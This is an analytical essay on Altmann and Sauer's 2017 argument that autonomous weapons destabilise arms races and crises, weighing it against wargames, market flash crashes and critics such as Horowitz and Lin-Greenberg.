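# Altmann and Sauer on autonomous weapons and crisis stability

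## What do Altmann and Sauer claim, and what do they mean by stability?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Most of the public argument about such weapons concerns law and ethics, such as whether software can tell a soldier from a civilian or whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. Altmann and Sauer (2017) focus instead on the risk of war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, published in the international security journal *Survival*, they argue that these weapons will spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises between armed rivals more likely to end in war, and that governments should ban them before anyone fields them. They reason from the history of the Cold War and from what remotely piloted drones (uncrewed aircraft that a human flies from a distance)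 have already changed, and they offer no formal model or new data.

### The authors and where the article came from

Jürgen Altmann is a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund who studies new military technologies and how to control them before they arrive. Frank Sauer is a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and the author of a book on deterrence and the non-use of American nuclear weapons. Both disclose on the article's first page that they belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small association of academics and other experts.

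Altmann and Sauer's membership in ICRAC affects how one reads their article. Altmann founded the group in 2009 with Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, and ICRAC now lists him as a vice-chair. The founders already wanted states to discuss a prohibition, and they wrote in ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". At a workshop in Berlin a year later, Altmann and Sauer both endorsed a longer statement, which warned that armed robots could speed up warfare and "destabilize regional and global security". ICRAC (2016), in a statement that Altmann read to a United Nations meeting, described itself as a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that lobbies for a ban. It was still a member when it sent its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025). Altmann and Sauer had therefore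 held the article's conclusion for at least seven years when they published it, which makes the article advocacy as well as analysis but is no objection to its argument.

The *Survival* article grew out of several shorter pieces from 2016. Altmann and Sauer set out nearly the whole argument in a blog post, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"*, a few days before delegates met in Geneva that April under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. At the meeting, Altmann warned that two sets of autonomous weapons running secret combat algorithms would interact in ways nobody could anticipate (ICRAC 2016). In October, Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) gave strategic stability a single paragraph in its list of objections, most of them legal and ethical. Sauer's website notice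 of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) presents the *Survival* article as a deeper version of the blog post. The article has proper definitions of stability, a fuller account of why governments might attack deliberately, and a comparison of a ban with weaker measures. It also restricts the argument's scope, which the blog post did not.

### Which weapons the argument is about

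Altmann and Sauer use the definition of an autonomous weapon in the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a person chooses each target. The directive classes a homing missile as semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target before firing and the missile then guides itself there.

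Some weapons have fit the Pentagon's definition for decades. Sauer gives two examples, the Phalanx gun that protects warships and Israel's Iron Dome, both of which can shoot down incoming missiles or shells without waiting for a person to press a button. Altmann and Sauer exclude such weapons, which they call *automatic*. An automatic defence is stationary or mounted on a ship or trailer, fires at objects, not people, and repeats pre-programmed actions within tight limits in a fairly predictable setting. An *autonomous* system, as they use the word, would move through open and changing surroundings for a long time, attack many kinds of target, including individual people, and perhaps learn while operating.

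They admit that the line between automatic and autonomous weapons is blurry. Some defences already fire back at the source of incoming shells, and it is hard to say which kind of weapon these are, or even whether they are defending or attacking. Sauer calls the distinction "artificial" because autonomy comes in degrees, and notes that a few advanced missiles, such as the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, can already do their own targeting in the last phase of flight.

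This makes Altmann and Sauer's concept narrower than the definition they quote. The Department of Defense explicitly counted systems that a human supervises and can override, and it allowed their use for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Phalanx. Altmann and Sauer's statement that autonomous weapon systems "are not yet operational" is true only in their narrower sense, so the long service of ship defences does not contradict it.

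The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced the 2012 directive and slightly changed the definition. The new version, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), says "an operator" instead of "a human operator". The term is still disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what it means.

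### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to race for new arms or to strike first in a crisis. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Altmann and Sauer take its two parts from a 1985 report on missile defence by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions.

*Arms-race stability* concerns how planned deployments affect "the scope and pace of the arms race". A weapon counts as destabilising if one side's deployment provokes the other to deploy it too, which then provokes a still larger deployment by the first. The Office of Technology Assessment allowed that an unstable race might even suit the United States, if superior technology let it win at an acceptable cost. Altmann and Sauer do not consider that possibility. They regard an uncontrolled build-up as dangerous because it makes crises more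 likely by worsening the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe.

Altmann and Sauer also widen the 1985 definition, which describes two powers reacting to each other, to include the spread of weapons to states and groups that had none. They think an arms race is especially hard to stop when a new technology seems close and promises a clear advantage, because each side then acts partly on guesses about the other's progress, and the weapons are likely to arrive before any treaty.

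*Crisis stability* concerns what happens once a confrontation has begun. The Office of Technology Assessment defined it as the degree to which the character of each side's forces might "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". A weapon is destabilising in this sense if it adds a reason to attack, especially a reason to "attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". This matters even if neither government wants war, because a leader who thinks war is coming anyway has to consider how much worse it would be to attack second.

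Suppose a leader expects a loss of C₁ from a war in which their own side strikes first, and C₂ from a war in which the enemy does. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike if the leader waits, and count peace as no loss. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × C₂ and striking has a loss of C₁, so striking first looks better once p is greater than C₁/C₂. If the two losses are 90 and 100, the leader must be more than 90% sure of an attack before pre-empting makes sense, but if they are 20 and 100, anything over 20% is enough. The report therefore recommended forces that reduce the advantage of striking first, such as missiles that can survive an attack. It also pointed out that such forces lower p, because a leader who sees that the enemy would gain little from striking first has less reason to fear an attack.

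Altmann and Sauer use the standard example of a destabilising weapon, the missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), each of which can hit a different target. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up all its missiles to destroy 50 silos, and its rival would still have 50 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, 20 missiles would carry the 200 warheads needed to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker would still have 80 missiles in reserve.

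In general, if each missile carries m warheads and destroying a silo takes k warheads, each missile fired destroys m/k missiles on the ground. In the example, m/k rises from one half to five. Each side now has a strong reason to fire first and knows that the other does too, even though the two sides are as equal as before and neither's intentions have changed.

The real balance also depended on submarines. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a Defense Department estimate that part of the Soviet SS-18 missile force could alone destroy more than 80% of American silos, but it still judged the situation fairly stable because submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate. A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike has what strategists call a second-strike capability. Even so, MIRVs increased the pressure on both governments to launch on warning, in the 10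 to 30 minutes before the enemy's warheads arrived. Altmann and Sauer fear that autonomous weapons will cut the time for a decision to seconds or less.

The example also shows how the two kinds of stability affect each other. The arms race produced MIRVs, which made crises more dangerous. Fear of a first strike in turn encouraged states to build more arms, and Altmann and Sauer cite nuclear submarines as a case.

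The 1985 definitions deal only with nuclear weapons, while most autonomous weapons would carry conventional ones. Altmann and Sauer therefore extend the concept to the outbreak of a conventional war and to escalation from conventional to nuclear war. They have a precedent in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose signatories committed themselves to removing the capability for surprise attack. They also make a bigger choice, which they don't mention, in assuming that a decisive military edge is destabilising. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that some strategists rejected its whole approach. One of them, Colin Gray, thought the balance stable only if the West could expect to defeat the Soviet Union and survive, so on his view a weapon that gives the right side a decisive edge is stabilising.

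### Escalation that nobody chose

Altmann and Sauer worry most about unintended escalation, meaning a step to war, or to a higher level of violence, that no government chose. Writers on the subject usually divide it into two kinds. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, uses *accidental* escalation for the result of something that nobody meant to happen, such as a drone firing on a foreign ship because of a faulty sensor. Escalation is *inadvertent* when a government acts deliberately but does not realise that its rival will see the act as a step towards war. For example, an admiral might move a group of drones closer to a rival's fleet as a precaution, and the rival might take this for the start of an attack.

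Altmann and Sauer do not separate accidental from inadvertent escalation, and call both "unwanted escalation". Some of their triggers are malfunctions and others are misread manoeuvres. Their most distinctive case fits neither category neatly. Two sets of software each work as their designers intended, but together they produce an attack that neither designer foresaw. Inadvertent is probably the better label, since both governments chose to deploy the weapons. But unlike in the older examples of inadvertent escalation, no human chose the move that set off the fighting.

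### The argument in outline

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Speed wins fights. A weapon that waits for a distant operator's command reacts later than one that does not, so militaries in competition will remove the human from the decision to attack.
2. The technology spreads easily, because much of it is civilian and the crucial part is software.
3. Once a leading state deploys autonomous weapons, its rivals will do the same, and an arms race follows.
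4. In a crisis the rivals' weapons will operate close to one another, many of them in swarms (large groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves), and will react to each other too fast for people to step in.
5. An error or an unforeseen reaction can then turn the crisis into a war, or a limited war into a larger one. Swarms also give governments a new reason to attack first on purpose.
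6. States should therefore agree on a binding ban while nobody yet has the weapons.

Altmann and Sauer vary in how strongly they state their claims. In the introduction they write that autonomous weapons are "bound to foment an arms race", but ten pages later they write that developing these weapons "could well trigger" one. Throughout their discussion of accidents, they say only that escalation "could" happen. They are most fairly read as claiming that autonomous weapons raise the risk of war, not that they make it certain. Their case for a ban also depends on the further judgment that a ban would do better than a moratorium, a code of conduct or a deal among the leading military powers, and they argue for this separately.

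They also limit the argument, in a short passage near the end of the section on crises. They write that swarms need not cause escalation under all conditions, and that the mechanisms they describe "would not take effect" where one side has no autonomous weapons. A state that sends autonomous drones against insurgents who have none may do a great deal of harm, but its software has no opposing software to react to. This makes the second and third steps more important than they seem. If one country could keep the technology to itself, the encounter in step 4 would never happen, so the danger of runaway escalation depends on the weapons spreading to rivals. The limit fits less well with the other half of step 5, where they argue in part that uncrewed weapons make force politically easier to use by keeping soldiers out of danger. That holds whether or not the enemy has such weapons.

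## How could rival autonomous weapons start a war that neither side intended?

Altmann and Sauer describe a danger that begins in a severe political crisis, when both governments think war could break out. Each has swarms of autonomous weapons close to the other's, and the software that controls them must react to signs of an attack within a split second.

Suppose an eastern and a western fleet face each other in a narrow strait, and each has launched a swarm to protect its ships. The swarms end up a few hundred metres apart. A sensor in the eastern swarm then detects what looks like an attack. Altmann and Sauer suggest the cause could be sun glint that the software mistakes for a rocket flame, an unexpected move by the other side, or a malfunction. If the eastern swarm waited for confirmation and the attack were real, it might be destroyed before it could shoot back, so it fires. The western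 swarm returns fire, as its designers intended, and both swarms are now detecting real attacks. By the time an officer works out what happened, the swarms may have hit crewed ships.

The eastern swarm's decision follows the same arithmetic as a leader's decision to pre-empt. Suppose its designers expect to lose 10 drones in a fight that their own side starts and 100 in a fight that the enemy starts. The software should then fire at any sign of attack that it rates as more than 10% likely to be real. The designers could raise that threshold by counting the harm of a war as well as the loss of drones, but their swarm would then lose more of its fights.

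### The value of a human check

The United States and the Soviet Union both received false warnings of nuclear attack, during the Cold War and after it. Altmann and Sauer mention warnings caused by sunlight reflected off clouds and by training tapes accidentally fed into the warning system. Each time, people checked again and held back, which they had time to do because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours.

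In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) describe the best-known case. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches and gave the warning its highest level of confidence. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, felt that something was wrong. He put the odds of a real attack at about even, which would have been enough for software with a 10% threshold to fire, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

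As an invented example, suppose that each encounter between two swarms has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger, and that there are 1,000 independent encounters. The chance of at least one false trigger is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If people catch 99% of false triggers before the weapons fire, the chance that at least one leads to firing falls to about 1%. If they catch only half, it is still 39%. Real encounters would not be fully independent, because drones that run the same software share the same faults, so false triggers would tend to cluster, with long quiet periods and then several at once.

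The catch rate matters because people often trust machines more than they should, which is called automation bias. In flight-simulator experiments cited by Horowitz and colleagues, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than people without one. A deadly example came early in the 2003 Iraq war, when crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People had the final say on firing in both cases, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", and Patriot crews now train for such situations.

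The Patriot cases show that an automated weapon can pick the wrong target and that a human check can fail to stop it. They are not examples of runaway escalation, because the victims were allies and nobody shot back. Patriot is also closer to what Altmann and Sauer call an automatic defence than to a roaming swarm. Altmann and Sauer would presumably expect a swarm to make more mistakes, because it works in less predictable surroundings.

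### Why nobody can test the encounter in advance

Engineers usually find faults in software by testing it in the conditions where it will be used. Altmann and Sauer argue that this is impossible for a clash between enemy swarms. A military can test its swarm against a copy of itself or against a guess at the rival's software, but the rival keeps the real program secret, so the two programs first interact during a crisis.

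Altmann and Sauer add that nobody can work out every possible outcome beforehand. Even if two swarms had only 50 drones each, and each drone could only advance, hold or retreat, a single step would allow 3¹⁰⁰ combinations of moves, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because engineers never test every case. They test a large sample and infer the rest. This works for an airliner because next year's weather will resemble last year's, but it is less reliable against an enemy, who gains by doing what the other side did not prepare for. A rival's secret software is a highly unfamiliar environment, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications (2025)* lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of AI-powered weapons.

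More experience might not help much either. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy for a more adaptable one to defeat, so designers have to accept some unpredictability. Both sides would also keep replacing their software, so what they learned from one encounter might not apply to the next. Leys gives the example of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself and developed strategies so strange that experts described them as "from an alternate dimension".

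All this makes the outcome of an encounter hard to predict, but the encounter could also end without escalating. Altmann and Sauer use the example of markets to show that algorithms can drive each other to extremes.

### Runaway algorithms in markets

In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers were using algorithms that set each price based on the other. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose blog post Altmann and Sauer cite, worked out the rules. One seller charged 0.9983 times the other's price, which kept it slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.2706 times the first seller's price. Each round therefore raised the price by roughly 27%, enough to take a book from $100 to about $23 million in 52 rounds. Neither program malfunctioned, and either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

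Prices kept rising because the two factors multiplied to more than one. The same condition can apply to an exchange of fire. If each side answers every 10 shots with 12, the product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and the shooting grows by 44% each time both sides have replied. If one side instead answers every 10 shots with 6, the product is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the shooting gradually stops. One side can therefore calm an exchange on its own by firing back few enough shots. But a military that fears losing its swarm has little reason to program it that way.

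Altmann and Sauer's other example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US stock indices and the shares of major companies collapsed. Computerised high-frequency trading played an essential part. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, then stopped the slide. They worked because an authority can make all traders stop, and Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority has such power over states. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) makes the same comparison and calls the military equivalent a "flash war".

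The analogy is good evidence that two sensible rules can together produce an absurd result faster than people can follow. It is weaker evidence about how far a fight would go, because a swarm runs out of drones and ammunition, while a price can rise without limit. A clash between swarms would become a war only if it spread to other forces or governments decided to keep fighting.

Other differences make the military case look worse. Nobody bought the textbook, so the seller could correct the price at no cost, but a government can't undo the sinking of a ship. Altmann and Sauer also note that small crashes and interventions happen in markets every day, which gives regulators many chances to improve their rules. Militaries would have far fewer encounters to learn from, and each could do much more damage.

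### Would militaries give up control?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz makes the main case for expecting restraint. He argues that militaries "want their systems to work" and like to have full control over their weapons. They therefore have strong reasons to avoid handing decisions to unreliable software and to train their people against automation bias. Horowitz is writing mainly about nuclear forces, where the case for caution is strongest, and says the evidence so far is "nascent" at best.

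Horowitz had applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020), Horowitz argued that the speed of such weapons could tempt a government to strike first, but that doubts about its own weapons, and about how the enemy's would respond, could hold it back. Altmann and Sauer accept part of this, acknowledging that fast weapons might shoot at their own side and that this gives militaries a reason to keep people involved in the decision.

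One reply is that, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, a military has to weigh safety against effectiveness in a competition. An airline can put safety first because nobody is trying to shoot down its planes. But a commander who expects the enemy's weapons to react in a second will find it hard to insist on a human check that takes thirty seconds.

Militaries can also overestimate how much control they have. Horowitz expects overconfidence to be most dangerous when a technology is new and people believe it works better than it does. The Patriot crews had full authority over their weapons but still deferred to the automated system.

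The strongest reply to the objection comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2021) warned that even AI systems that work properly could speed up combat until people can no longer control it. In the example of the two fleets, the western swarm works as designed. Better testing would make the first mistake less likely, but it would not slow down the response.

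Horowitz is closer to Altmann and Sauer than this exchange suggests. In remarks published in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz saw a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces. The three disagree mostly about how far caution will offset that risk.

### How fast would the fighting be?

Another objection is that the speed of software often doesn't matter, because the weapon still has to reach its target. A small drone flying at 30 metres per second needs more than five minutes to cover 10 kilometres, which is enough time to call a commander. It covers one kilometre in 33 seconds and 100 metres in about three. A missile flying at 300 metres per second still takes 33 seconds to cover 10 kilometres.

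An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan supports the objection, drawing on a classification by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military. Missile defence and cyber defence are in the group that must act at machine speed. Swarms and loitering weapons, which search an area for a target before attacking, are in a slower group that leaves time for people to stay involved.

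Altmann and Sauer's split second is therefore realistic only where the swarms are very close together. They say "in close proximity", but treat it as a detail of the setting, although most of their argument depends on it. Two fleets that kept their swarms 10 kilometres apart would have some of the minutes that saved the Cold War powers. But rival forces tend to move close to each other in a crisis, to watch the other side or show resolve.

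A clash lasting a few seconds can also set off a slower conflict. If it knocked out a radar or a communications link, the side that lost the equipment might mistake the damage for the start of a planned attack. Its leaders would then have time to think, but their evidence would be misleading.

### Evidence from two wargames

RAND ran a wargame on these questions for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future in which China was the dominant power in East Asia, while the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous weapons. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation". The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

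In the game that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article describes, an AI system advised China to blockade one Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which caused more casualties. After the game, the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

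This escalation was unintended, but it only partly fits the kind that Altmann and Sauer describe. According to the article, much of it came from an AI-directed move that the other side could not interpret, and from the belief that destroying uncrewed craft carried little risk. Neither cause depends on split-second reactions.

The game also suggests why caution might not last. Japan and the United States kept people in charge of most decisions and exposed mainly machines to attack, which RAND judged the less escalatory combination. But this left them reacting to China, which relied more on AI and set the pace. This was a single game, and different players might have produced a different outcome.

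A larger experiment at Stanford University tested what people do after an autonomous weapon makes a deadly mistake. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, put 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group. The carrier group had a new AI system that could run all its ships' defences, with or without a person approving each shot.

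In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using the system. The researchers told some teams that it assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time and others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. This is some evidence against Horowitz's argument, which implies that officials would restrict a less reliable weapon more tightly. With only 48 teams, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

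In the second move, the president had switched the system on regardless of the team's advice, and a destroyer had fired on the militia boats, killing many of the people on board. Some teams then learned that China was using the incident to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others learned that China had condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn from around the carrier group. This difference did change what the teams chose to do.

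Teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second in 94% of cases, and teams that started with de-escalatory actions turned aggressive in 65%. The aggressive category was broad, which makes these figures less alarming. For the second move, Lamparth and colleagues included almost everything except diplomacy and economic incentives, even gathering intelligence and acting to preserve the status quo, and they call the classification subjective. Every team also faced the same misfire, so the experiment did not test whether a human gunner's mistake would have led to a calmer response.

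No second swarm shot back in this game, and the teams had time to talk. The game therefore covers the stage after the first shots, when leaders decide whether an accident becomes a war. The effect of China's posture suggests that the other side's restraint can still make a difference at that stage, if the weapons have stopped firing long enough for leaders to notice it.

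## Would autonomous weapons make governments readier to strike first?

Altmann and Sauer also describe how a government could start a war deliberately, without a malfunction or a misread manoeuvre, if its leader concludes that the new weapons have made attacking a better option. They expect three things to push leaders towards that conclusion: fewer casualties for the attacker, low cost, and swarms that are hard to defend against.

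### Three incentives to attack

Altmann and Sauer expect the fall in casualties to matter most in democracies, because a government that sends machines doesn't have to explain dead soldiers to its voters. They quote Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, who warned in 2013 that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" in other countries. Autonomy would make this easier still, because a weapon that needs no radio link to a pilot is harder to detect.

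Altmann and Sauer use Perdix, a very small American drone, as their example of low cost. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense showed 103 of them flying as a swarm. Fighter jets can release them in flight, and the plan was to 3D-print them in large batches and treat them as disposable.

Swarms are hard to stop because they can arrive from many directions at once. Each small drone would carry a few hundred grams at most, but that is enough to kill a political or military leader or damage sensitive equipment. If an air base can shoot down 30 drones before the rest arrive, 10 get through in an attack by 40, and 70 get through in an attack by 100. Sending two and a half times as many drones produces seven times as many hits, but the attacker can afford this only if the drones are cheap.

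Altmann and Sauer argue that the three combined give a strong reason to attack first. They concede that none of the three is radically new by itself, and that a low price does not necessarily make a government more likely to use a weapon.

The claim that autonomous weapons encourage pre-emption depends mostly on swarming. Pre-empting makes sense once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds C₁/C₂, the loss from going first divided by the loss from going second. If the losses are 40 and 80, the threshold is 50%. Weapons that halve the losses in any war reduce them to 20 and 40, which leaves the threshold at 50%. But if swarms let whoever moves first cripple the other's air bases, the losses might become 20 and 100, and the threshold drops to 20%. Fewer casualties and lower costs can still tempt a government that wants something and isn't afraid of being attacked, but that danger is closer to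 ordinary aggression than to crisis instability.

Swarms might not favour the first mover as much as Altmann and Sauer assume. Cheap drones hidden in hundreds of sheds are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so the victim could answer with a swarm of its own. In that respect, swarms resemble single-warhead missiles more than multiple-warhead ones. Altmann and Sauer also admit that nobody yet knew how drones would fare against countermeasures such as lasers, microwaves, nets and trained hunting birds.

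### The wargame they cite

Altmann and Sauer write that wargames had "recently confirmed" that uncrewed systems make leaders readier to use force. They cite CNAS's *Game of Drones*, published in June 2016, which reports on a two-day game held in October 2015. Four teams represented two major powers, a minor power and an armed group in 12 fictional scenarios, using only technology that already existed.

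The players took risks with drones that they might not have taken with piloted aircraft. They flew them over rivals' territory to spy, and one major power used them to join a murky conflict for which it had little political will. CNAS concluded that drones lowered the threshold for military action in some circumstances, making states more likely to enter conflicts.

Altmann and Sauer leave out some of the game's other results. When a team needed to show resolve, it tended to choose traditional forces, because sending a drone looked hesitant. State teams shot down intruding drones without much thought and suffered little backlash. CNAS therefore described drones as a more gradual step up the escalation ladder. It judged them less likely than a fighter jet to provoke a serious response, though easier to misread.

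"Confirmed" is too strong for this evidence. Every team had drones in every scenario, so CNAS had no drone-free games for comparison, and the finding about lower thresholds depends on judgments of what players would have done without drones. *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, makes a similar but broader criticism, that researchers have used only literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames to explore claims that AI is destabilising.

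### What officers do when a drone is shot down

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames that included the comparison CNAS lacked. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) starts with two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

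One pair of incidents could differ for many reasons, so Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with US military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a commander after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. The scenarios differed only in the type of aircraft and the resulting deaths. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

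All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a retaliatory military strike, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the crew's bodies. An Army colonel on one of these teams said, "The gloves are off." None of the four drone teams recommended a strike. Some of their members made jokes ("Send them a bill for the MQ-1"), and the teams chose diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

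Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group.

The games could not show whether the teams were reacting to the deaths or to the kind of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers on a similar scenario, varying whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

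Keeping soldiers out of danger may make a confrontation easier to start, but it also removes a strong reason to escalate one, which weakens part of Altmann and Sauer's argument. Lin-Greenberg accepts both effects. States may deploy drones more often than crewed aircraft, and Lin-Greenberg found in a further wargame that they may also be readier to shoot down a rival's drones. The result would be more small confrontations, each less likely to grow.

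If drones make incidents more frequent but less likely to escalate, war could become more or less likely, depending on the size of each change. Suppose two rivals have 10 incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 2% chance of turning into serious fighting. That gives an average of 0.2 serious clashes a year. If drones raise the number of incidents to 30 but cut the chance to 0.5%, the average falls to 0.15. With 60 incidents at the same 0.5% chance, it rises to 0.3. Nobody has good estimates of the number of incidents or the chance of escalation.

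Lin-Greenberg tested remotely piloted drones, not autonomous weapons. In the games, the aircraft that was attacked was unarmed, and people had time to discuss how to respond. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if two swarms exchanged fire in seconds, or if a state had just lost half its air force to a surprise attack. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to fade if losses mount, and to fade sooner for a state with few drones. RAND's 2020 wargame suggested that players who think destroying machines is safe can gradually escalate to killing people.

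### Does a cheaper war tempt governments?

The most direct study of the question is *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy. RAND released it in July 2026, but the author submitted it in August 2023. Its main part is a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the attacker's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of war, or raising the political benefits of fighting.

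A simplified example shows the kind of combined effect that Altmann and Sauer have in mind. Let q be the attacker's chance of winning, V the value of the prize, B the political benefit of fighting and C the cost. Attacking is worthwhile if qV + B is greater than C. If q is 40%, V is 100, B is 5 and C is 50, the attacker expects to lose 5 and does not attack. If q rises to 43%, B rises to 6 and C falls to 48, the attacker expects to gain 1, although none of these changes alone would be enough to make attacking worthwhile.

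The dissertation's author says that none of the three effects is guaranteed and that each would encourage America's competitors only marginally. The defender's technology also matters. The author advises the United States to invest in winning and in mobilising cheaply, since a rival is more likely to believe a promise to defend a third country if keeping it costs less. That advice is hard to reconcile with a ban, because it treats better American weapons as part of the solution.

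The author also surveyed Russians about a proposed military intervention and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on their support. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the idea that leaders gain public backing by sending robots. But Altmann and Sauer make this claim "especially" about democracies, so Russia is a poor place to test it. Lin-Greenberg cites earlier studies in which the American public was more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft.

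Other researchers at RAND are more optimistic. In a July 2025 study quoted in *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, they wrote that AI's net effect "may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability". That judgment covers AI in general, not just weapons, and the article says the arguments behind it need more scrutiny.

There are good reasons to doubt that autonomous weapons will let governments fight a major war without losing many soldiers. Machines protect an attacker's soldiers only while the enemy has no way to reach them, and a government that wants territory eventually has to send people to hold it. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones heavily and still lost very large numbers of soldiers. It is more plausible that autonomous weapons would tempt governments into raids, assassinations and limited strikes. A leader could still misjudge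 what a limited strike will lead to, and cheap weapons make that mistake easier to make.

### The threat to nuclear forces

Altmann and Sauer think the incentive to attack is most dangerous when the targets include nuclear forces. Swarms carrying conventional explosives could attack missile launchers and command systems, or vulnerable parts such as antennas, sensors and air intakes. Underwater drones could follow the submarines that many nuclear states rely on for their second-strike capability. These drones would not need to be armed, since they could report a submarine's position to armed systems.

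Altmann and Sauer trace the worry about a disarming strike to the precision weapons of the 1990s. They note that the United States and Russia acknowledged the problem of conventionally armed long-range missiles in their 2010 New START treaty. They argue that the mere possibility of such a strike would increase "nervousness and distrust" between nuclear-armed rivals, though they don't say that it would work or that anyone would want to try it.

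Horowitz doubts that the possibility is very real. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* he points out that an attacker must not only find mobile missile launchers but also track them all at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and get the weapons there before the launchers move. A drone flying at 30 metres per second needs 56 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, in which time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 37 kilometres away. Drones already circling overhead would avoid this delay, but only if they could survive there.

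The attacker also needs near-perfect results. If it has a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. On average, five would survive. Even at 99% per launcher, at least one launcher would survive about two times in five.

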